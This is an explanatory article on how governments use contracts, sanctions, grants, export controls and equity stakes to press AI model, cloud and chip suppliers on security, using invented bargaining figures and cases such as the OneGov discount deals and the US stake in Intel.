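# Government leverage over AI model, cloud and chip suppliers for safety and security compliance

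## What governments ask of AI, cloud and chip suppliers

Government leverage over AI suppliers is a state's ability to get companies that build AI models, rent out computing power or make chips to do things they otherwise wouldn't. The state does this by rewarding compliance or penalising refusal, for instance by offering a contract or threatening to withhold a licence. Its aims include keeping official data safe, testing new models before their public release and keeping advanced chips out of certain countries. This leverage is hard to use because the state runs a growing part of its own work on these companies' products, and a ministry that bars its model supplier may have no replacement ready.

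### Chips, cloud and models

The industry has three layers. The bottom layer is the specialised chips that do the calculations. Cloud providers form the middle layer, putting those chips in data centres and renting out the computing power. The top layer is foundation models, which are large AI models trained for general use that many products and agencies build on.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, account for much of the rest. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with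 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover chips for phones and other goods as well as for AI. TSMC's share is probably higher for the most advanced AI chips, and its most advanced production lines were already running at full capacity.

Three American companies lead the cloud market. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of the $168 billion that customers spent worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). No other company had more than 4%. Over the year, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three. AI makes up only about a third of cloud spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so ownership of AI chips is a better guide to who controls AI computing power. By Epoch AI's count, which does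 not capture every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of that power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

There is no equally clear figure for models, partly because one model can sell under several brands. The models that a very large buyer offers its staff give some idea of the market. The US Department of Defense opened GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the addition of special versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. These three companies and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are nearly all of the American developers that matter most to Washington.

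The layers also overlap. Google designs chips, runs the third-largest cloud and builds Gemini. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its own chips. OpenAI mostly rents its computing power on long contracts and runs mainly on Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several nominally separate models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. An agency that buys a rival model as a backup may therefore find both models running in the same company's data centres.

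### How a model reaches an agency

The simplest way for an agency to get an AI model is through a contract with its developer. The second is through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, offers Claude to its cloud customers through Bedrock. The third is to buy another company's product that includes the model. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the platforms of the data-analysis contractor Palantir, both in wide federal use, as products that include Claude. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites press reports that the Defense Department used Claude, through its Palantir contract, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

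How an agency buys a model affects enforcement. When the model comes inside a contractor's product, the agency's contract is with the contractor, so it can place conditions on the developer only through an agreement to which it is not a party. Goodwin and Salem also raise a problem that no contract covers. Programmers use Claude to write software, and nobody can reliably identify the resulting code afterwards. An agency could therefore remove every product that contains Claude and still run software that Claude helped to write.

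The United States publishes the most detailed count of government AI use. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 federal uses in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) adds that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half. Brookings reports the same 2025 total but growth of 69% rather than GovExec's 105%, because its percentages imply a 2024 total of roughly 2,130. Most entries do not identify who built the system, but contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems whose entries do.

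The inventory is a poor guide to dependence. GovExec found Copilot in 102 entries and Claude in 25, which would put Claude in fewer than one in a hundred uses. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies may leave out national-security uses. Some of the Copilot entries may also run on Claude. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify AI that comes inside ordinary commercial software as a group, because counting every instance would be impracticable. Agencies count AI inside ordinary office software least, though it is probably the hardest kind to remove.

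Military use appears to be much heavier. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI official, said in September 2026 that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil. According to his account in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before the platform opened, which makes the increase about 25-fold in nine months. These figures count people who open the tool, so they give little indication of what would stop working without it.

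### Four roles towards the same firm

A state deals with AI suppliers as a buyer, regulator, national-security authority, and investor or promoter. As a buyer, it wants a good product at a fair price, without interruptions. As a regulator, it sets rules for every firm in the market, including those it doesn't buy from; the European Union's AI Act is the main example. As a national-security authority, it can act on secret information and with fewer procedural limits, for instance by controlling exports or declaring a supplier a risk. As an investor or promoter, it wants the firm to do well. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Stanley was speaking as a promoter when he called the American labs' "commercial dominance" something the department wanted to harness.

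These roles can conflict. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government access to advanced AI models before their developers share them with others. Officials had planned on 90 days of access, but the order gives them 30. Press reports called this cut critical to winning over a sceptical industry, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). A security authority would want the longer period because testers with more time find more, while a promoter would worry that two more months of delay would hurt American firms.

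Government roles such as buying from these suppliers, licensing their exports and promoting their growth usually belong to different offices that do not answer to one another. A procurement official who wants a supplier to meet a security condition may have no say over export licences, while an official elsewhere is telling the same company how much the country needs it to grow. A well-connected supplier can take its complaint to whichever office is most sympathetic. The state has a great deal of formal power over these firms, but any one official may be able to use only part of it.

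### The demands

Most of what governments ask for falls under five headings. The oldest is protection of data. In the United States, a cloud service normally needs a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP before it may handle official data. Governments now also want model weights protected. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report how they guarded their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a demand may not last if it rests on an executive order alone. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty by law, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

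The June 2026 order covers access for testing. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, uses a classified procedure to assess a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", the government gets its 30 days of access. The scheme is voluntary because, according to Just Security, the order cites no statute and courts would quickly stop any attempt to make it compulsory. Just Security thinks the leading developers stand to gain from agreeing, because a scheme they help design can protect their position against smaller rivals. If that is right, voluntary demands can be effective, but mainly when they suit the firms that receive them.

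The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, along with the steps they are taking in response. The American order calls for a voluntary clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share software flaws and fixes.

One demand on chip suppliers is to track their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require a way to check which country an export-controlled chip is in.

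The fifth demand limits who may use a model. Under the June order, developers work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get a new model before everyone else. The order does not define a trusted partner or specify how long the early access lasts. Just Security interprets the order as allowing a model to stay restricted to these partners indefinitely, with the government and a few companies deciding who joins them. A security measure like this can also grant a commercial privilege, so a supplier that complies eagerly may have commercial motives.

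Governments sometimes ask suppliers to remove limits rather than add them. Developers set usage limits, in contracts or software, on what customers may do with a model. According to the Savage Minds commentary *Perilous Surrender*, the Defense Department demanded the freedom to use any generative AI it bought for all "lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk.

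The department can reasonably argue that legislatures and courts decide what an army may do, and that a private company should not add its own veto. The company can just as reasonably reply that the law has not caught up with what its product can do, and that nobody is obliged to sell a tool for every use that is not yet illegal. Goodwin and Salem are uneasy about both positions. They worry that a company's resolve, rather than a legal rule, stood in the way of autonomous weapons, and they want Congress to settle the question. The state can use the same threats to force a supplier to add a safeguard or to drop one.

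### Leverage and dependence

Dependence is how much the state would lose, and for how long, if a supplier withdrew its product or cooperation. Losing a chatbot that two million people use may cause only a few days of complaints if another is already available to them. Losing a model that a contractor has built into targeting or logistics software could disrupt work for months, even if it has only a few hundred users. Marciniak notes that a customer adapts its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier over time. A customer that switches has to redo each of these, and a count of use cases doesn't measure that work.

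When the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, it gave them six months, and later allowed some continued use. Goodwin and Salem take the delay as a sign that the motive was institutional pressure more than a real security fear. But agencies' inability to replace Claude any faster would explain the delay at least as well. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, and suppliers presumably have the same trouble when they try to judge how serious a threat is.

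A government can depend on a supplier and still have leverage over it, because the two can have different sources. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "chokepoint effect" for a state's ability to control other parties' access to a crucial point in a network. A government may badly need a chip designer's products and still decide, through export licences, which foreign customers the designer can sell to. A small country that hardly uses a foreign model may lose nothing by banning it, yet have no leverage over the developer because the lost sales would be tiny. Leverage depends on how much each side would lose if the relationship ended, and on whether the state can make its demand without ending it.

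## Measuring dependence before making a demand

A threat to an AI supplier works only if the supplier believes it, and a supplier has little reason to believe a threat if carrying it out would hurt the government more than help it. An official can roughly estimate the harm and benefit to the government before making a demand. The hardest part is usually finding out how much the government's own offices would lose.

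### When a supplier believes a threat

Suppose a government tells a supplier to meet a security requirement or face a sanction. Complying would cost the supplier an amount C, including engineering work and lost business. The sanction would cost it L. The supplier can't be sure that the sanction will come, so it assigns it a probability p. It complies if

p × L > C.

The government has its own sum to do. Carrying out the sanction would disrupt its work at a cost of D. Enforcing the requirement would be worth V, which includes the security problem it removes and the lesson for other suppliers. If the supplier refuses, the government carries out the sanction only if

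V > D.

The first condition depends on the second. A supplier that knows the government's figures will set p near one if V exceeds D and near zero if it doesn't, in which case the size of L hardly matters.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a ministry wants its model supplier to tighten control over which employees can see official data. Compliance would cost the supplier $100 million, and enforcing the rule is worth $300 million to the state.

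| Threat | Supplier's loss (L) | State's disruption (D) | Would the state carry it out? | Does the supplier comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the product from all agencies | 400 | 600 | No | No |
| Freeze new orders | 150 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Freeze new orders after years of wider adoption | 150 | 350 | No | No |
| Fine the supplier | 150 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Removal would hurt the supplier most, but the supplier can ignore the threat because the ministry would lose 600 to gain 300. The freeze would hurt the supplier much less, but it works because the ministry would go through with it and the supplier would lose more by refusing (150) than by complying (100). The same freeze fails a few years later because agencies by then run more of their work on the product and need new orders for extra capacity, renewals and upgrades.

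A fine doesn't interrupt supply unless the supplier retaliates. The supplier is unlikely to leave, since that would cost it about as much as being removed (400), while paying the fine would cost only 150. It could more plausibly end a discount, slow its technical support or hold back a new model. The threat of a fine is credible as long as the ministry expects retaliation to cost it no more than 300. Neither the fine nor the freeze can make the supplier accept a demand that costs it more than 150, so the sanction also limits what the ministry can demand.

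In practice the supplier has to guess at the government's figures, so the severity of the threat matters again. The supplier should give in to the threat of removal once it thinks the chance of removal exceeds 25%, because a quarter of 400 is 100. For the freeze or the fine, the chance has to exceed two thirds. A government whose leaders might value enforcement at far more than 300 can therefore secure compliance with a threat that looks irrational from the figures alone. But if the supplier refuses and the government doesn't act, other suppliers will take the next threat less seriously.

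Courts can also lower p. A judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the Trump administration must lift its ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*. A supplier that expects to win such a ruling will take the threat less seriously from the start.

D depends on the deadline. Removing a product overnight might cost the ministry 600, while removing it over six months might cost 250 because agencies can move their work in an orderly way. A threat to remove the product over six months would then be more believable, though it would also give the supplier longer to sue or lobby.

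An outside observer can't see V or D but can often see whether a government has prepared to switch suppliers. A government that has tested a replacement and budgeted for the switch has taken steps that a bluffing government would skip. Exemptions suggest that a government is less ready to switch, since each one marks an office that couldn't manage without the product. Ministers' public statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make.

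The same calculation applies when a government wants a supplier to drop a usage limit. C may then include losing staff and customers, and giving up a principle the company wants to keep. Some suppliers may put C above the value of any government contract, so even a believable threat would fail against them.

### Power, hold-up and trade dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's power over another as the amount of the other's resistance it could overcome, and set this equal to the other's dependence. A party's dependence rises with how much it wants what its partner provides, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternatives. Since partners usually depend on each other, each has some power over the other. Emerson argued that equal power doesn't cancel out, so two parties who need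 each other badly can both exert a lot of control.

In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now needs the other less and slowly comes to dominate, although the other has done nothing differently. Similarly, a government can lose leverage over a supplier when the supplier's private business grows quickly, even if the government's own use of the product stays the same.

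Emerson described four ways the weaker side can restore the balance: wanting the thing less, finding other sources, making the stronger side value the relationship more, or depriving the stronger side of its alternatives. For a government, these might mean using less AI, signing contracts with several suppliers, becoming a customer that a company is proud to name, and buying jointly with other governments. Emerson distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side learns to mind a demand less but the imbalance remains. A regulator does something similar when it relaxes its standards because it is tired of arguing. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High cloud despite serious reservations about its security, which may be an example.

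Emerson's scheme fits AI procurement badly because it gives each side a single amount of power. In the invented example, the state would lose 600 from a complete break and the supplier would lose 400, so the supplier has the advantage. But the early freeze still works because the state can end part of the relationship and keep the rest. Emerson also treated a group as a single actor, whereas different government offices may want different things from the same company.

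Emerson's theory does little to explain why a buyer who starts with many alternatives can end up with few. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many qualified firms may bid for a contract at first. The buyer and the winner then make investments that would be worth much less with anyone else, such as special equipment, staff training and know-how gained on the job. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, neither can leave the other without losing much of that value. Whenever the contract needs to change, each can haggle over who gets the benefit. Economists call it "hold-up" when one party exploits the other's sunk investment.

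The timing of a security requirement can matter as much as the sanction behind it. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that all complex contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, so an agency may need to add a requirement after signing. If the agency puts the requirement in its original tender, several bidders compete to meet it. If it adds the requirement in the third year, it has to negotiate with the one company its staff already rely on.

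Williamson also proposed a test for critics of an existing arrangement. They have to describe a better one that people could put in place, and count the cost of switching to it. If no such alternative offers a net gain, Williamson presumed the existing arrangement to be efficient, unless the obstacles to change were unfair (predatory behaviour by the incumbent, for instance). The test is useful for officials who dislike a supplier, because a rival product may be cheaper and safer but still not worth switching to this year.

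Hold-up theory applies most strongly when both sides have made investments specific to their relationship, which AI suppliers mostly have not. A foundation model serves many other customers, so its developer wastes little specialised investment when one agency leaves. The agency is usually the side that has adapted to the product. Exceptions include data centres and model versions built for classified work. Suppliers of these have reason to worry, because a government can change the law as well as the contract, and can make new demands once the company has spent the money.

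Albert Hirschman, another economist, studied dependence between countries. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) dealt in part with Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of eastern Europe. Hirschman distinguished two effects of trade on national power. The supply effect is that trade gives a country access to strategic goods. Countries' efforts to become self-sufficient in semiconductors are a modern version of this, according to an essay on interest.co.nz. The influence effect is the power a country has over its partners because it could interrupt the trade. This power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade, when adjusting to its loss would be slower and more painful, and when the domestic groups that live off the trade are stronger.

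Hirschman's point about those inside groups is his most useful addition for a government that buys AI. Staff who like a tool, contractors who have built on it and officials who championed it will all argue from within the government against sanctioning its supplier. Hirschman noted that Germany first turned to its neighbours before Hitler took power, because it had debts and a weak currency. An agency can likewise come to depend on a supplier through a series of ordinary purchases, without anyone planning it.

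Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to show that the less dependent side doesn't automatically win political concessions. It can use its advantage to get better commercial terms. If it also wants a political concession, it has to give something up, and the exchange must leave both sides better off than bargaining over the commercial gains alone. On Wagner's reasoning, a large state whose tariffs already extract as much as they can from its partners has no trade advantage left to exchange for influence.

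The same could happen inside a government. If the purchasing office has already bargained a supplier down to the lowest price it will accept, the security office may have to pay separately for its own demand. Wagner's model has only two parties and assumes they know each other's figures, which a government and an AI company rarely do. Even so, an official should check whether a colleague has already used the state's leverage to get a discount.

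Hirschman's theory also concerned states, which can't legislate for each other. Many AI suppliers operate under the law of the government they bargain with, so that government can tax or investigate them whatever its position as a customer. Trade dependence is a better model for a small country that buys from a foreign company.

### Operational, informational and economic dependence

Three separate questions are more useful than a single figure for "dependence on AI": what work would stop, who holds the evidence and who needs the money. A single figure would hide differences that affect which threats are believable.

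Operational dependence is the work that a government could not do, or would do worse, without the product. Its two main measures are the time needed to replace the product and the share of missions affected. An official can list an agency's essential tasks, mark those that would fail within a day, a week and a month, and estimate how long each would take to restore by other means. The cost D is then roughly the weekly loss times the number of weeks needed to replace the product, plus the switching cost. In an invented example that leaves out switching costs, losing a tool would cost $50 million if the loss were $5 million a week and replacement took ten weeks. It would cost $600 million if the loss were $15 million a week and replacement took forty weeks.

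The people asked can easily underestimate the number of weeks, because they may never have tried to work without the product. A better method is to switch it off in one office for a few days and see what breaks. The official also has to ask contractors which models their products contain and whose cloud they run on.

Headcounts are a poor guide to dependence and are easy to misread. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, said in September 2026 that its AI agreements covered about 3.5 million federal employees, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT*. NDTV Profit reported this as 3.5 million employees who had used ChatGPT. But OpenAI counted only a little over one million government employees with access to ChatGPT, so the larger figure is almost certainly the number of employees reached by at least one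 of the AI agreements.

Informational dependence means relying on a supplier to find out whether it is keeping its promises. For example, in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from several federal agencies, including the one that looks after US nuclear weapons. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica found that a Microsoft engineer had warned colleagues about the flaw for years. Many federal employees were also on a cheaper Microsoft licence, the G3, which lacked security features that might have revealed the intrusion and helped investigators afterwards. To get those features, the government would have had to pay Microsoft more for the G5 licence.

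This kind of dependence weakens otherwise believable threats. In the invented example, the early freeze costs the supplier 150. If the ministry would detect only half of all violations, the expected loss falls to 75, so a supplier that would have to spend 100 to comply does better to break the rule. At that detection rate, a freeze would have to cost the supplier more than 200 to deter it. Better evidence may therefore achieve more than a harsher penalty, without interrupting anything.

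To measure informational dependence, an official can ask, for each requirement, who holds the relevant records, whether the government can get them without the supplier's consent, and how long a violation could go unnoticed. If only the supplier can check a requirement, the government has to take its word that it complied. OpenAI's September 2026 agreement with GSA requires the company to provide data on usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). That data should show far more about operational dependence than a headcount would, although OpenAI will collect it.

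Governments and suppliers depend on each other economically. The usual measure of a supplier's dependence is the share of its revenue that comes from government, including sales through cloud providers, resellers and contractors. If an agency provides 2% of a company's revenue, losing that business alone is unlikely to change the company's policy. But revenue share can understate the supplier's dependence. Government contracts may reassure other customers, such as banks and hospitals, and a sanction can frighten them off, so the supplier's total loss may be several times the value of the lost contracts. Some companies also value the relationship for reasons other than money. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has called the federal government the customer "that we're most devoted to".

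The government's economic dependence on a supplier is measured by how far the supplier could raise its price before the agency left. If an agency would accept an extra $20 million over the life of a contract to avoid a switch, the supplier can charge nearly that much more, or resist a security demand that the agency values at less than that. The official should also compare economic dependence with the other two kinds, since an agency could replace a cheap product within a week and still have no way of checking its security.

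### How cheap offers build lock-in

Hirschman noted that Germany paid its eastern neighbours more than world prices for their exports. AI and software companies have sold to government for far less than their usual prices. Both the neighbours and the government get used to terms they may not find elsewhere.

Microsoft's 2021 offer to federal agencies was at first a success for the government. The SolarWinds hack had embarrassed the company, and Senator Ron Wyden had urged the government to "reevaluate its dependence on Microsoft" before giving it more contracts. White House officials wanted the advanced security tools included in the licences that agencies already had. Microsoft would not provide them free permanently. Instead, at a White House summit that August, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. The company also offered agencies the G5 security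 features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

The consultants were essential. Few agencies had taken up an earlier free trial of a Microsoft auditing tool, partly because they still had to install the software and train people to use it. Former salespeople told ProPublica that the installation work would also make the upgrade hard to undo. The salespeople encouraged agencies to drop competing security products as redundant, and one manager asked for forecasts of which agencies would be paying customers once the offer ended. The G5's retail price was nearly 60% above the G3's. The Defense Department, which had refused the upgrade for years because of its cost, began paying when the free period ended, as did many civilian agencies.

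Microsoft answered that its sole goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies had no obligation to buy and could use other vendors. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and some agencies may have kept the upgrade because it was better. The offer did give agencies stronger protection quickly, as the White House had wanted. But an agency that had followed the advice to cancel rival products had fewer alternatives when Microsoft began charging. The government made its demand when Microsoft badly needed to repair its reputation, yet accepted a form of compliance that made the government more dependent on Microsoft.

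Several procurement lawyers thought the deals sidestepped, or possibly broke, rules against gifts and in favour of open competition. Microsoft pointed to written agreements that it would receive no payment for the consulting. The dispute matters for leverage because buyers have the most choice under open competition, and a free installation can decide the next contract before other suppliers can bid.

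In August 2025 GSA began announcing free and nearly free AI offers under OneGov, a programme that negotiates for the whole federal government. Each agency could get ChatGPT for $1 for a year, and Anthropic agreed to the same price for Claude days later. Google's Gemini followed at 47 cents and xAI's Grok at 42 cents. Microsoft made Copilot free to eligible federal users for up to 12 months, according to BTW Media. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned in August that the $1 deals could make the government reliant on these companies when their systems failed or leaked data.

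Agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026. In August, Birgit Smeltzer, who runs the GSA office that handles the deals, said that prices would "eventually increase", as FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reported. The price of ChatGPT rose on 1 October, when agencies began paying by use, at half OpenAI's standard price, under an agreement that lasts until the end of 2028. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* adds that the agreement has no access fee or spending commitment. Anthropic extended its own $1 deal for Claude by one month, to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

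GSA has a reasonable defence. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its buying service, said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. They could also try several companies' models at almost no cost, whereas Microsoft's 2021 offer favoured a single supplier. A chat assistant is probably easier to replace than a department-wide security suite. Some agencies used the offers to negotiate their own contracts. The Copilot deal also waived some of the fees for moving data out of Microsoft's cloud, which lowers switching costs.

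Agencies may become more dependent on a model as they connect it to their records, write software around it and redesign jobs on the assumption that it will be available. If the supplier charges by usage, their bills grow too, and GSA warns that such costs "can grow quickly". The new OpenAI agreement includes most-favoured pricing, according to Bot Mutiny. Such clauses usually promise a buyer terms as good as those of comparable customers, but they don't normally stop a supplier from raising its price for everyone. A buyer with a 50% discount would still pay more after such an increase.

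A near-free deal also changes what the government can threaten. Cancelling a $1 contract takes $1 from the supplier, plus whatever it hoped to earn later. L therefore depends mostly on expected future earnings, while D grows with every office that adopts the product. Under usage-based pricing, the supplier has real income to lose, so a spending freeze is a stronger threat. Paying more may strengthen the government's bargaining position for a while, provided that it can still do its work when it stops paying.

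The best time for an agency to set conditions is before it accepts a cheap offer, when the supplier wants the users and the agency can still easily say no. The agency can ask the supplier to state the price that will apply after the trial, provide the agency's data in a format other products can read, and give it access to security records. Each of these would be harder to get a year later.

### Which levers interrupt the state's own supply

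An official with an estimate of D can rank the available levers by how much each would disrupt the government's own work. The ranking can change, because exclusion becomes less disruptive once a replacement has been tested, and a freeze on new orders becomes more disruptive as adoption spreads. Some suppliers are so important to the government that lawyers call them "too big to debar".

| Effect on the state's own supply | Lever | What the supplier could lose | What weakens the lever |
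|---|---|---|---|
| None | Money, land or investment with conditions attached | The benefit on offer | The supplier may have invested anyway |
| None, unless the supplier retaliates | Fine | Cash | Court challenges and poor evidence of violations |
| None directly | Refusing an export licence | Foreign sales | Foreign rivals and harm to the home industry |
| None directly | Requiring location verification for exported chips | Development costs and some foreign sales | Technical workarounds |
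| Delays new products | Pre-release review | Time on the market | Reliance on the supplier's cooperation |
| Delays new products | Refusing security authorisation for a new service | New government business | Agencies that want the service quickly |
| Limits growth, and more as adoption spreads | Freezing new orders | Future government sales | Contracts that bring in little revenue |
| Cuts off existing use | Exclusion | Current and future government sales | Long replacement times and exemptions |
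| Cuts off existing use, in government and outside it | Ordering a model off the market | All sales of that model | Disruption to the supplier's other customers |

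## Offering money, land or investment in return

A government can offer a supplier a benefit, such as a grant or a site for a data centre, on condition that the supplier meets a security or safety requirement. This is the mildest lever because, if the supplier declines, the government keeps its money and its agencies go on using the product. The main drawback is that the government loses much of its leverage over the supplier once it has paid.

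### Why payment weakens a condition

Suppose a government offers a chipmaker $300 million to improve the security of its factories, and the work would cost the company $100 million. Before paying, the government can easily enforce the condition by withholding the money if the company does nothing. If the government pays the full amount at the start, the company already has the money and will do the work only if it expects to lose more than $100 million by breaking its promise.

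Grant agreements often address this with a clawback, a term that lets the government demand its money back. Here the clawback puts 300 at stake, so the company will comply if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one third. But like any other threat, a clawback is credible only if the government would still want to carry it out after the company refused. Governments usually subsidise factories because they want them built, and a company in financial trouble may be unable to finish them if it has to repay the grant. Such a company is also more likely to break the grant's conditions.

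A government can pay in stages, holding back part of the money until an inspector has approved the work. The company will then finish the work to get the final payment, and the government won't have to recover any money. This works well for a job with an end date, but less well for a promise that lasts for years after the final payment, such as a promise not to build factories in a rival country.

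### The CHIPS Act grants

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion to expand chipmaking in the United States, and Intel became its largest beneficiary, according to the L.A. Times commentary *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). The Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for its factories. It tied the payments to milestones such as finishing construction or reaching production targets, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (2026).

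Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when President Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing". The administration held back the rest while it renegotiated. In August it released the money in exchange for shares and dropped many of the original conditions. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), an investor filing of 27 August, sets out these changes.

| Term of the factory award | Original agreement | After August 2025 |
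|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel met milestones | The remaining $5.695 billion at once |
| Government share of unusually high cash flow from the projects | Yes | No |
| Workforce policies | Yes | Only what the law requires |
| Limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on spending the award on dividends or share buybacks | Yes | Yes |

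The Act's main security conditions, its limits on foreign expansion and research, still apply to Intel, so a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) overstated the problem when it objected that Intel had received the money with "no meaningful strings attached". Commerce may be able to reclaim some or all of the award if Intel breaks those conditions. But Commerce has nothing left to withhold under the factory award, so it has exchanged its strongest means of enforcement for a weaker one.

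Intel also gave weaker evidence for the August payment. Under the milestones, it had to show progress on its factories before it was paid. For the August payment, it instead certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which it could have done without finishing a factory.

### Land, power and guaranteed purchases

Land and electricity suit long-running conditions better than cash does, because a data centre needs both for as long as it operates. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer federal sites to companies building AI data centres. In return, the companies would have to pay for construction, meet security standards and take part in evaluations of the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before any company had built a data centre on those terms. His replacement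 order offers federal land and faster permits to large projects but does not require similar model evaluations.

A government landlord could end the lease of a company that broke such a condition. That would cut off every customer served from the building, possibly including the government's own agencies, so the threat becomes less believable as the number of customers grows. It might be better to release electricity in blocks and require a security inspection before each one. Refusing the next block would slow the company's growth without shutting anything down. Permits are harder to use this way because the developer mostly needs them before construction.

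With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a certain amount of a product if it meets a standard. It pays on delivery, so it can check the product first. Intel's work under Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme that supports chipmaking for the US government, is similar. Intel can earn up to $3.2 billion under the programme, and it transfers shares to the government at $20 each as the payments arrive. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel released about 24 million shares in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, which implies payments of roughly $480 million. Most of the money therefore still depends on Intel meeting the programme's terms.

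A purchase commitment can make a government more dependent on a supplier. An agency that guarantees orders to one supplier for ten years helps that supplier meet a standard, but probably also discourages other suppliers from trying.

### The government's stake in Intel

Under the August 2025 agreement, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, to the Commerce Department. The government would pay $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August. This money was the rest of the factory grant and the Secure Enclave payments, all of which the government had already awarded.

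Documents from a shareholder lawsuit show how the deal came about. Trump had publicly told Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, then met him at the White House and praised him. A week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

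The shareholder who brought the case calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and that it won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act allows such transactions. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Whether the deal was an inducement or a threat depends on what Intel could otherwise have expected. If it could expect nothing, it received $8.9 billion for a tenth of its shares. If it could expect the government to honour the awards, it gave up those shares for faster payment and fewer conditions. Intel was short of cash and could not easily wait, and the administration was causing the delay. The tactic worked without interrupting any supply, but it may make later offers less effective, because a company that thinks the government might reopen a grant agreement will do less in return for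 one. Intel warned investors that other governments might try to convert their grants into shares.

The agreement gives the government two unusual financial tools, one of which is a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The warrant applies only if Intel's ownership of its chipmaking business falls below 51% within five years. At the closing price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, using it would have let the government buy about $15 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. Other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. The warrant is a believable deterrent because the government would profit from using it and would not have to prove harm in court.

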